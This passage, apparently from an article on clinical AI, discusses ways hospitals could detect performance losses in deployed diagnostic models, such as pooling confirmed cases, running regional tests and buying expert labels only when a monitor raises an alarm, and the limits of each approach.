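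To detect smaller losses, hospitals that use the same model could pool their confirmed cases, or a regional screening programme could test the model for all of them, as researchers did for eight retinopathy systems in London. But a pooled result can hide a failure at one hospital, so each would still need its own small check. A hospital could also save money by paying for expert labels only after a monitor raises an alarm, as Kore and colleagues suggest, though it would then miss any loss that the monitor can't detect. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models, so we know little about how well such arrangements work in routine care.
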